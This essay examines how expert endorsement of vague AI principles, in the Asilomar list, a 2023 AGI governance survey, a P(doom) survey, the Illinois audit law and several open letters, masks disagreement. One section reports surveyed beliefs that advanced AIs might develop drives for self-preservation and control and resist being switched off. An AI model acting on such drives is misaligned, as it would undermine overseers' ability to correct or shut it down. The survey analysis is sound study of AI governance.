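# What expert endorsement of vague AI principles reveals and hides about real disagreement

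## What it means to endorse a principle, and what agreement can consist of

Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments, professional societies and nonprofit groups have published many lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88 percent of them published after 2016. Experts sign these lists, vote on them at conferences and rate individual principles in surveys. Organisers often report approval of 90 percent or more and present the result to companies and regulators as a guide to what experts want.

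One of the best-known lists is a set of 23 principles from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. Under the tenth, "Value Alignment", designers should build highly autonomous AI systems so that "their goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as the systems run. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90 percent of the participants supported each principle on the final list. Such wide support for the tenth is unsurprising, since hardly anyone would argue for AI that works against human values.

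Soon afterwards, *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) reported interviews with researchers who had signed. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal found the word "assured" too strong, because perfect alignment may be impossible, and would have accepted a promise to do one's best. Toby Walsh wanted to remove the word "highly", so that the principle would cover systems with very little autonomy, and he wanted people to start enforcing it at once. Francesca Rossi of IBM would have extended it to systems that only advise human decision-makers. They also differed about the values. Rossi spoke of embedding "values that we all agree on" in machines, while Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that humanity has no such common set and that even the shared values change with time. Each of these people is correctly counted as an endorser, but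 the count doesn't show what they agreed on.

### Forms of endorsement

An endorsement is a recorded approval of a sentence. Endorsements can take several forms, which differ in who sees them and in the drawbacks of giving or refusing them.

Anyone can publicly endorse the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) by adding their name, and more than 5,700 people had done so by 2026. A lower and presumably older tally on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so only about a third of those signers worked in the field. Signing takes a minute and commits the signer to no particular action. Signers endorse all 23 principles at once and can't exclude any they disagree with. There is no record of people who read the list and didn't sign, so nobody can use the signatures to calculate what percentage of experts endorse the principles.

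The conference vote did have a denominator, because the organisers asked everyone who attended how far they supported each version of each principle, after small groups had discussed the wording face to face. A vote like this can record dissent as well as support, but only among attendees, and anyone who objected in a small group did so in front of colleagues.

Respondents to an anonymous survey don't have to answer in front of an audience. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts about companies that try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts, received 51 responses and kept the names separate from the answers. Disagreeing took one click, the same as agreeing. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on up to 50 statements, or roughly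 fifteen seconds per answer.

Disagreeing is hard when a committee writes a report together, as the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI has done. Members hear one another's objections, and a member who cannot accept a sentence has to hold up the text or dissent openly. Outsiders usually see only the final text, without a count of how many members agreed with it.

An anonymous answer is better evidence than a signature of what someone privately thinks of a sentence. But a legislator looking for allies may care more about what people will support in public, and a signature is better evidence of that.

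### Four things that people call "vague"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the standard definition that a term is vague if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not help. "Powerful" is vague in the same way in the AGI survey's statement that labs should commission outside audits before they deploy powerful models. Some models are clearly powerful and some clearly are not, but for some in between, no amount of further testing would settle the matter, because the doubt is about the word. One can draw a line, say at a certain amount of computing power used in training, but that gives the word a new meaning.

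Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, as "bat" does. "Transparency" was the most common principle in the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, appearing in 73 of them. They found that it covered both explainability, which is a property of a system whose workings people can follow, and disclosure, which is something a company does. A company could disclose everything it knows about a model that nobody can explain. A speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but someone who calls a middling model "powerful" can't clear up the vagueness that way.

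A sentence is underspecified if it leaves out something that anyone acting on it would have to fill in, such as who must act, when, how much, or what to give up for it. This can happen even if no word in the sentence has a double meaning. Another statement in the AGI survey was that labs should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor". The researchers left the choice of agency open on purpose. They also gave no dates for any of the practices, and acknowledged that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of a time several years away.

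Mere generality looks similar but is often harmless. A general term covers many kinds of thing and applies clearly to all of them, as "AI system" covers both a spam filter and a chatbot. It causes trouble when an endorser has only part of that range in mind. The Stanford entry on vagueness gives the example of a South African girl who says that no elephant can be domesticated, but grows less sure when she learns that Asia has elephants of another species. Similarly, an expert who is thinking of chatbots may agree that outside auditors should examine AI systems, then take it back when somebody mentions spam filters.

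Not all specialists draw these distinctions the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats underspecification and generality together, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. The distinctions matter to anyone reading a survey because they call for different follow-up questions. One would ask respondents which meaning of an ambiguous term they had in mind, how they would classify particular cases under a vague term, and what details they would add to an underspecified demand.

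### Five layers of agreement

People who endorse the same principle may agree on its wording, its meaning, how it applies to cases, its priority against other goals, and the reasons for it. They can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the next. For example, if two experts, Ruth and Anders, both tick "strongly agree" beside the sentence "AI systems should be subject to human oversight", they agree on its wording.

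Suppose Ruth means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and Anders means that a person must be able to watch the system and switch it off. They have then approved the same sentence but different requirements. (The nearest Asilomar principle allows a third, because it lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and they might choose to hand a decision over entirely.) Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, calls this merely verbal agreement, provided that at least one of them wrongly believes they think alike. In Koch's example, two prime ministers agree that events in a third country demand "a strong signal" from them, but one means economic benefits and the other means sanctions. Koch also separates agreement, a match between attitudes, from accord, an exchange of words that express matching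 attitudes or appear to. A page of signatures records something very close to accord. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess called this kind of mistake "pseudoagreement", and Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, starts with a listener who hears a sentence and nods, which is as slight an act as clicking an answer in a survey.

Even if Ruth comes to agree with Anders that oversight requires a person who can watch the system and stop it, they can still disagree about whether a particular case meets that requirement. A bank runs software that blocks suspicious card payments within milliseconds, and a team reviews the blocked payments every Monday. Anders thinks this satisfies the principle because the team can turn the software off whenever it likes. Ruth thinks it does not, because by Monday the customer has already spent a weekend without money. *Principles alone cannot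 guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide conflicts that appear only when someone tries to apply a principle.

Or suppose they also agree about the bank. In an understaffed hospital at night, an AI system ranks patients by urgency, and the doctor who watches it cannot also be on the ward. Both experts accept that oversight here requires the doctor. Ruth would take the doctor off the ward to provide it, and Anders would not. The statement on the questionnaire mentioned no competing goal, so both could strongly agree with it in good faith. Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted ranking of principles for settling such conflicts.

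They might even agree about the hospital for different reasons. Ruth wants oversight because today's systems make mistakes that people can catch. Anders wants it because he thinks a patient is owed a human being who answers for the decision. For now, they would vote the same way on every case. If systems come to make fewer mistakes than the people watching them, only Anders's reason would still apply.

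The layers are ordered for convenience, and people can skip one. If a person can switch a system off and approves each of its decisions, the system satisfies both of the meanings that Ruth and Anders began with. They could therefore agree about that system without noticing that they understood the principle differently.

Real endorsers disagree in the same places. Jobin and colleagues found that the 84 documents converge on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy), but that their issuers differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, what they apply to and how to carry them out. Issuers defended transparency as a way to reduce harm, meet legal needs, build trust or serve democracy. Some wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of how data is used, a system's limitations or the investments behind it.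 Data protection offices and nonprofit organisations were the main proponents of audits, and the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

The people who signed at Asilomar also differed in their reasons and priorities. One principle there warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that "of course" he agreed, because he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But the principle bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he thought worrying about that was a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Yampolskiy, whose signature looks the same as Weld's on the list, backed the principle because he thought safety work should prepare for AI to become maximally capable.

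### Percent agreement and mean agreement

Surveys usually measure endorsement on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, most often five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The AGI survey scored its five answers as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and also offered "I don't know" as a choice outside the scale.

Percent agreement = 100 × (number who somewhat agree + number who strongly agree) ÷ (number who gave any answer, including "I don't know")

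Mean agreement = (sum of the values of all answers on the scale) ÷ (number of answers on the scale, leaving out "I don't know")

Four of the statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, each with 51 answers, show how the numbers behave.

| AGI labs should… | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Percent agreement | Mean |
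|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 92.2 | 1.61 |
| deploy powerful models in stages | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 92.2 | 1.33 |
| avoid releases likely to create hype around AGI | 0 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 17 | 0 | 86.3 | 1.18 |
| comply with information security standards | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 31 | 7 | 78.4 | 1.48 |

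For pausing, 47 of 51 experts (92.2 percent) agreed, 38 of them strongly. The values of all the responses add up to −2 − 1 + 0 + 9 + 76 = 82, so the mean is 82 ÷ 51 = 1.61. The same percentage agreed with staged deployment, but only 25 experts strongly agreed. Reporting only the percentages would make the two practices look equally popular.

The order of the practices in the last two rows even depends on the measure. Avoiding hype has the higher percent agreement, but security standards have the higher mean. This is partly because the seven people who did not know are counted in the percentage for security standards but not in the mean. Without them, the percentage would be 90.9 (40 of 44).

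The mean can hide serious disagreement too. It is 1 if every respondent somewhat agrees, but it is also 1 if three quarters strongly agree and one quarter strongly disagree. Averaging also treats the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", and respondents may not use the words that way.

Even the full row of counts doesn't show what the experts meant by "strongly". One may have meant that they were certain a pause would be right, another that pausing mattered more than the other 49 practices. The survey's researchers did not ask for reasons, and they wrote that the "why", "how", and "when" of each practice were still up for debate.

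A near-unanimous figure is direct evidence of agreement in wording, since the clicks record approval of a sentence. How strongly it supports the other layers of agreement depends on how the organisers chose and wrote the sentence, how they put it to people, and what else they asked.

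## What surveys of AI experts found when nearly everyone agreed

Seven of the 50 statements in the AGI survey each won the agreement of 50 of the 51 experts, or 98 percent, compared with 92.2 percent each for pausing and staged deployment. According to these statements, AGI labs (the companies that try to build AGI) should assess risks before deploying a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, hire outside "red teams" to attack the model in search of weaknesses, restrict what customers can do with it, monitor how they use it, and check research for possible harms before publishing it. *New Survey*, a post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported "overwhelming support" for several of these practices.

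### The 2023 survey

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the same researchers wanted to find out which practices already had broad support, so that companies could adopt them and regulators could build on them. They hand-picked 92 people to invite, going organisation by organisation and looking at publications and jobs. Of the 51 who answered, 25 worked at AGI labs, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. The researchers considered this an authoritative sample of a small field. They also admitted that it leaned towards people they knew and people with a record in AGI safety and governance, so they probably didn't invite anyone who thinks AGI is a marketing term.

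The experts had to rate 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. On average, 85.2 percent of those who rated a statement agreed with it. The experts gave 2,285 ratings, and only 103 were "somewhat disagree" or "strongly disagree".

The only statement without majority agreement was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed (42.1 percent), 5 disagreed, 11 chose the midpoint and 6 did not know, so the low figure reflects indecision more than opposition. The statements with the next-lowest means were that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones (21 of 37 agreed) and that they should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment (23 of 39).

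Each of these three practices would have a company help its rivals or hold back a product that beats theirs. Even so, lab staff rated all three higher on average than people from civil society did, so they did not drag the figures down. The researchers wondered whether some respondents thought labs could not feasibly notify one another. At a workshop they held during the survey, participants also named antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation between labs.

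The sector averages, on a scale from −2 to 2, suggest that the three groups had different things in mind when they supported outside scrutiny.

| AGI labs should… | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| let other labs' researchers scrutinise powerful models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
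| register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| notify state actors before deploying powerful models | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

All three groups supported audits equally. Lab staff were more supportive than the others of inspection by researchers from other labs, and less supportive of pausing and of telling a government their plans in advance. These differences are only suggestive, because no difference on any single statement was statistically significant, and only 12 academics and civil society respondents rated the statement about inspection by other labs' researchers.

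The researchers did find a significant difference when they pooled all the statements. The mean was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, which they took to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. That conclusion is shaky because pooling counts one person's 50 answers as if they came from 50 people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Lab staff's lead over academics also disappears if each statement is given equal weight. Averaging the item-by-item means in the paper's appendix gives 1.42 for lab staff, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academics.

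### What the researchers and their reviewers made of the agreement

The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", since others could take the practices with broad support and work out the details. (Whether abstraction does useful work of this kind is a separate question, which comes up later.)

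Two of the statements did name particular standards as examples, and the answers show that strong agreement can fall when a principle becomes more specific. Nearly everyone agreed that labs should take extensive measures to identify and evaluate risks before deployment, 47 of them strongly. But only 14 strongly agreed that labs should adopt an "enterprise risk management framework", a statement that gave two published frameworks as examples, and 13 said they did not know. The researchers concluded that many respondents had never heard of such frameworks and that the survey should have explained the idea better. That is probably right, but it also means that a good number of people who were sure that labs should manage risk had no view on one of the standard ways to do it.

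The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated it highly and found it valuable for policy. Their criticisms were about what the agreement meant. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may have been overrepresented, and that it is hard to tell from abstract agreement what would happen in practice. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed a product's release. The survey results don't show this, because none of the 50 statements paired a practice with its drawbacks.

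The second evaluator noticed a possible circularity. The researchers had taken some statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and lab staff made up about half of the people who rated them. OpenAI, for instance, had announced before the survey that it planned to commission outside audits. Lab staff did not rate audits higher than everyone else did, which suggests that the circularity did not matter much there. But it may have had a subtler effect, because people in any sector are unlikely to find a practice radical once companies have accepted it.

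The evaluators also doubted the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The respondents had said only what labs should do. Showing that labs fall short also requires knowing what they actually do, and for that the researchers relied on patchy public information. For example, they found no sign that the labs had a board risk committee or a chief risk officer, but a company might have either without announcing it.

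### When the same experts answer neighbouring questions

None of the 50 statements was the opposite of another, so the survey gave respondents few chances to qualify what they had agreed to. By contrast, the questionnaire in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) included some statements that were sympathetic to worries about AI and some that were dismissive. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field wrote the nine statements by going through 42 interviews with AI experts, with help from a language model, and picking out their most common objections to worrying about AI. Most of the 111 respondents were academics who work on machine learning. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

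The experts look united on one statement, that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Seventy-seven percent agreed with it (the paper's abstract gives 78%). The other rows in the table come from the same questionnaire. The means are on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Percent agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
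|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

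Some people must have agreed with both of the first two statements. If 77 percent agreed with one and 43 percent with the other, then at least 77 + 43 − 100 = 20 percent agreed with both, provided that the same people answered both questions. The average industry respondent was on the agreeing side of the midpoint for each. (A few may simply have a habit of agreeing with whatever a survey puts in front of them, which a later section takes up.)

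A person can consistently agree with both statements, believing that newspapers exaggerate the danger from AI and still wanting the people who build it to keep the danger in mind. But agreement with both shows how little the first statement commits anyone to. It leaves open how likely a catastrophe is, how much time researchers should spend on it, and whether "concerned" means worried or merely responsible. Field lists the result under "professional responsibility", which fits the second meaning, but a respondent could easily have had the first in mind.

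Respondents also differed about what the catastrophe would be. Field asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and one replied that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. A third thought the biggest danger was that people dismissed catastrophe as impossible. All of them could have agreed that researchers should be concerned and still worked on different problems.

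Field found that some of the beliefs formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". In the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected sufficiently advanced AIs to spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool outlook tended to want AGI sooner.

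The data don't quite show two camps of experts, although the names imply them. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, people's views on one statement account for only about 6 percent of the variation in their views on the other, so plenty of people will hold one belief in a cluster without the rest. Respondents may be spread along a line from one outlook to the other, with many in the middle.

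Field suggests that the outlooks differ partly because some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The contrast was starker for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can control and check systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15 percent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

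Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity with the arguments, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives only limited support to the theory that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and then rated the nine statements again. Their answers barely changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. If people were sceptical mainly because they hadn't met the arguments, at least some might have changed their minds, though five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

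The percentages are only rough estimates. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and the roughly 10 percent who responded may have been more interested in AI safety than those who didn't. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and most came from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field was working. Their means in the table may be based on just seven people, since each is a multiple of one-seventh, and that is too few to say much about safety researchers in general. The contrast between 77 and 43 percent is more reliable, because it compares answers from the same sample and there were too few safety researchers to produce it.

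### Third-party audits, from a survey item to a law

The statement on audits in the 2023 survey was that AGI labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Forty-three people strongly agreed, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. The statement specifies who commissions the audit and when, but not who may conduct it, what the auditor can see, or what happens if the result is bad. Either a week of testing by a friendly consultancy or six months of work by a team with full access to the lab would satisfy it.

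Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, gave 76 experts a fuller description of outside audits. A government or an independent third party would assess a model before deployment to help judge its safety. The auditor would have access to an interface for fine-tuning the model (training it further) or to other suitable technical means. The researchers then asked the experts how far they agreed that such audits would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

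In 2024, between 62 and 87 percent agreed that audits would work, depending on the risk, whereas 98 percent had agreed in 2023 that labs should use them. Too much else changed between the surveys to attribute the lower figures to a sharper question. Someone might support audits as a sensible precaution but doubt that they would reduce discrimination much. The respondents were also different: only 7.9 percent in 2024 came from industry, and many specialized in elections, infrastructure or bias. The figures for risk assessments before deployment were lower too, at between 70 and 86 percent, compared with 98 percent in 2023.

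In the 2024 survey, the researchers probably increased agreement by telling respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They did this to focus attention on the value of each measure, but it also removed several of the usual reasons for doubting audits.

The more useful additions were a question about priorities and room for comments. Uuk and colleagues asked each expert to choose the ten of 27 measures that would work best together. Almost two-thirds included audits, which is more informative than simple approval because a respondent can approve of all 27. In the comments, experts valued an outsider's unbiased view. They also worried that there were no standard methods for evaluating models, that auditors might lack independence or expertise, and that audits alone might miss long-term or complex risks.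 Some of these doubts concerned matters that the 2023 statement had left out.

Legislators can't leave as much open, because a company has to know what counts as compliance. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of this kind. Details below that the guide doesn't cover come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it.

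| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | a third party | a government or an independent third party | a competent third party that the company hires, with no financial interest on either side |
| Object of the audit | the model | the model | the company's compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks |
| Timing | before deployment | before deployment | every year, from 2028 |
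| Access | not stated | a fine-tuning interface or other technical means | all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| If the result is bad | not stated | not stated | a public report, and possible penalties for breaking the rules |

The second row matters most. The 51 experts had endorsed audits of models. The Illinois Act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied. An auditor could therefore give a company a clean report without testing its latest model. The 2023 survey had a separate statement about audits of a lab's governance structures, which is closer to what Illinois now requires. Of the 37 people who rated it, 32 agreed, but fewer than half strongly agreed, compared with 84 percent for model audits.

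The timing also differs. Because the audit is annual, a company can release a model in February and not be audited until the following January. The Act's rules on outside assessments of models are less strict. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, which could presumably be not at all.

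The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is firmer about auditor independence. Its engrossed text lets the developer pay the auditor but doesn't let the payment, or its size, depend on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Someone who wanted the government to do the auditing, which the 2024 item allowed, would not get that from the Act.

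According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive unredacted versions of the documents that the company publishes under the Act, but the company may impose security and confidentiality measures. In the engrossed bill, these could include limits on taking notes and a requirement to read the material on the company's premises. The audit clause doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test the model would have to argue that testing was "reasonably necessary" for checking compliance.

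The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The engrossed bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for later ones. The same limits apply to a company that breaks its own framework. The audit duty covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The audit clause does not stop a company from releasing a model after a bad report.

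The Act also had to replace the word "powerful". It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These definitions make it much easier to tell which models and dangers count, but they also exclude much that an endorser might have cared about, including most of the discrimination and damage to elections that Uuk and colleagues asked about.

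California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which Illinois partly modelled its own law, require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Unlike the Illinois law, they don't require annual independent audits. All three laws let companies satisfy some duties by following equivalent federal rules, but Morrison Foerster points out that only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits.

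These differences don't show that the 51 experts were divided between the California position and the Illinois one. Legislators wrote the laws later and under pressures of their own, and the 2023 survey could not have included a question about an audit clause that did not yet exist. Some of the experts may consider the clause a good start, and others may think it misses the point because it doesn't require tests of the model before release. It is also unclear why the one person who somewhat disagreed did so. That person may have opposed audits, or may have wanted a government to carry them out instead of a firm that the company had picked.

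## How drafting and selection remove disagreement before the count

The 2023 AGI survey reported results for all 50 of its statements, including the one that fewer than half of the respondents supported. For most lists of principles, organisers merge proposals, soften the wording and drop whatever too few people support before they publish, so the figure they report describes only what is left. The Asilomar principles are a good example because the organisers described how they made them.

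### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute wanted the 2017 conference to identify the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". Before the meeting, the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They then shortened the list by looking for overlaps and for entries they could simplify. Opinions found in several reports were presumably more likely to survive this step than those that appeared in only one or that other reports contradicted.

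Next, the organisers surveyed attendees before the conference, asking for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups improved some of the principles, wrote several new ones, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. All the attendees then said how much they supported each version, and the organisers kept only principles with at least 90 percent support.

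These steps are sensible for anyone who wants a text that many people will accept, but they make "at least 90 percent support" a condition for inclusion rather than a finding about the field. You can't learn the ages of a town's residents from the audience at a cinema that admits only adults. Any principle that made the Asilomar list would have had at least 90 percent support, however much the attendees disagreed about everything else.

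Knowing how many candidates failed, and by how much, would be more informative. The votes on competing versions would be especially useful. Suppose 91 percent had supported a value alignment principle for "highly autonomous" systems, but only 72 percent had supported a version without the word "highly", the wording Toby Walsh would have preferred. Those figures would show that about a fifth of the attendees accepted the principle only for highly autonomous systems, a disagreement readers can't see when only the winning version is published.

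Offering several versions also gives a principle several chances to pass, and some will pass by luck. Imagine a very large field in which 87 percent of experts support a statement. If 100 of them, picked at random, vote on it, the chance that at least 90 say yes is a little under one in four. Statements that only just clear a threshold will therefore tend to do worse when someone puts them to a new group. (The Asilomar attendees were not a random sample of AI researchers in any case. How organisers choose a panel is the subject of a later section.)

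### What a threshold does to the average

In a hypothetical set of 30 candidate statements, support rises in steps of two points from 41 percent to 99 percent. Mean support is 70 percent, and five of the statements lack majority support. The table shows what happens if the organisers publish only the statements that reach a certain level of support.

| Minimum support for inclusion | Statements kept | Mean support of those kept |
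|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 80% |
| 80% | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 95% |

If the organisers set a 90 percent threshold, five of the 30 statements remain, with 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 percent support. Leaving out the other 25 raises average support from 70 to 95 percent without changing anyone's mind.

In a much more divided group, support for 30 statements might run from 12 percent to 99 percent in steps of three points. Mean support would be 55.5 percent, and 13 statements would lack a majority. Four statements would still reach the 90 percent threshold, with mean support of 94.5 percent. The two groups would publish almost identical reports, one with five principles and the other with four, and the second group could match the first group's total by drafting a few more uncontroversial candidates.

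The Asilomar vote identified 23 sentences about AI that nearly everyone at the conference would support. A group with nothing in common might have found none. But judging how much the attendees agreed overall would also require knowing how many sentences they had considered.

### How open letters filter disagreement

Open letters usually have no vote and no threshold. The organisers show a text to the people whose names they most want, and often revise it until enough of them will sign. Anyone who still objects stays off the list, and nobody counts the people who refused, so the list shows only support.

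In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks or remedies. He said a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The short statement attracted signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which compete to build the most advanced AI.

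The organisers also left out people who wanted to sign but didn't meet a certain standard, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. This is a reasonable way to show that eminent people are worried, but it makes the list even less useful as a sample of opinion.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 signatories among experts and public figures, and the total later passed 71,000. One of the organisers offered the statement to the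 chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

This absence is unusually informative because we know someone asked them. It suggests where part of the 2023 coalition split. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been willing to call the risk a global priority but would not publicly back a ban.

Most absences are harder to interpret. One OpenAI employee publicly explained that the statement was vague, that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and that laws built on such a text would probably turn out badly. Someone at a leading AI company privately told an organiser that he would have signed if he hadn't feared professional consequences. The first person disagreed with the statement and the second agreed, but a reader of the signature list can't distinguish them from each other or from someone who never saw the statement.

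### Write first or ask first?

In 2025, researchers on an online forum argued about how to draft such texts. Two campaigners had been circulating a different short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, and were frustrated that some researchers who shared their view would not sign. Some of these researchers said they found a term ambiguous or wanted the statement to mention their own main concern. Others objected that there was no clear mechanism for lifting the ban, or didn't want to put themselves forward, or doubted that they counted as experts.

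The campaigners replied that almost everyone would prefer a different wording, and that a short sentence with many names could create common knowledge in a way that a hundred careful essays could not. Experts and the public would know that many experts were worried, and would know that everyone else knew it too. The campaigners also pointed out that changing a word means asking everyone who has already signed whether they still agree.

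One group wrote a statement and then asked researchers to sign it. A critic thought the group should first have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign, and expected to go through several rounds of compromise. The critic believed that the Center for AI Safety had spent a long time reworking its 2023 sentence in this way. Another participant said that the organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* had secured some of their major signatories before showing it more widely.

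If the organisers write the text first, people who disagree refuse to sign, and the organisers could count them. If they ask for views first, fewer people will refuse, because the organisers will have already removed the disputed words. Asking first will usually produce a longer list of names and a text that its signatories like better, but it leaves less evidence of what they disagreed about unless somebody keeps the drafts.

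### The open letters of summer 2026

Three open letters came out within about two weeks in July 2026. In *We Must Act Now*, economists, AI researchers and executives urged policymakers and their own professions to study the economics of AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, companies asked American policymakers not to prematurely restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

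| Letter | Who signed | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We Must Act Now* (July 13) | individuals | more than 200 | nearly 2,000 by July 15 |
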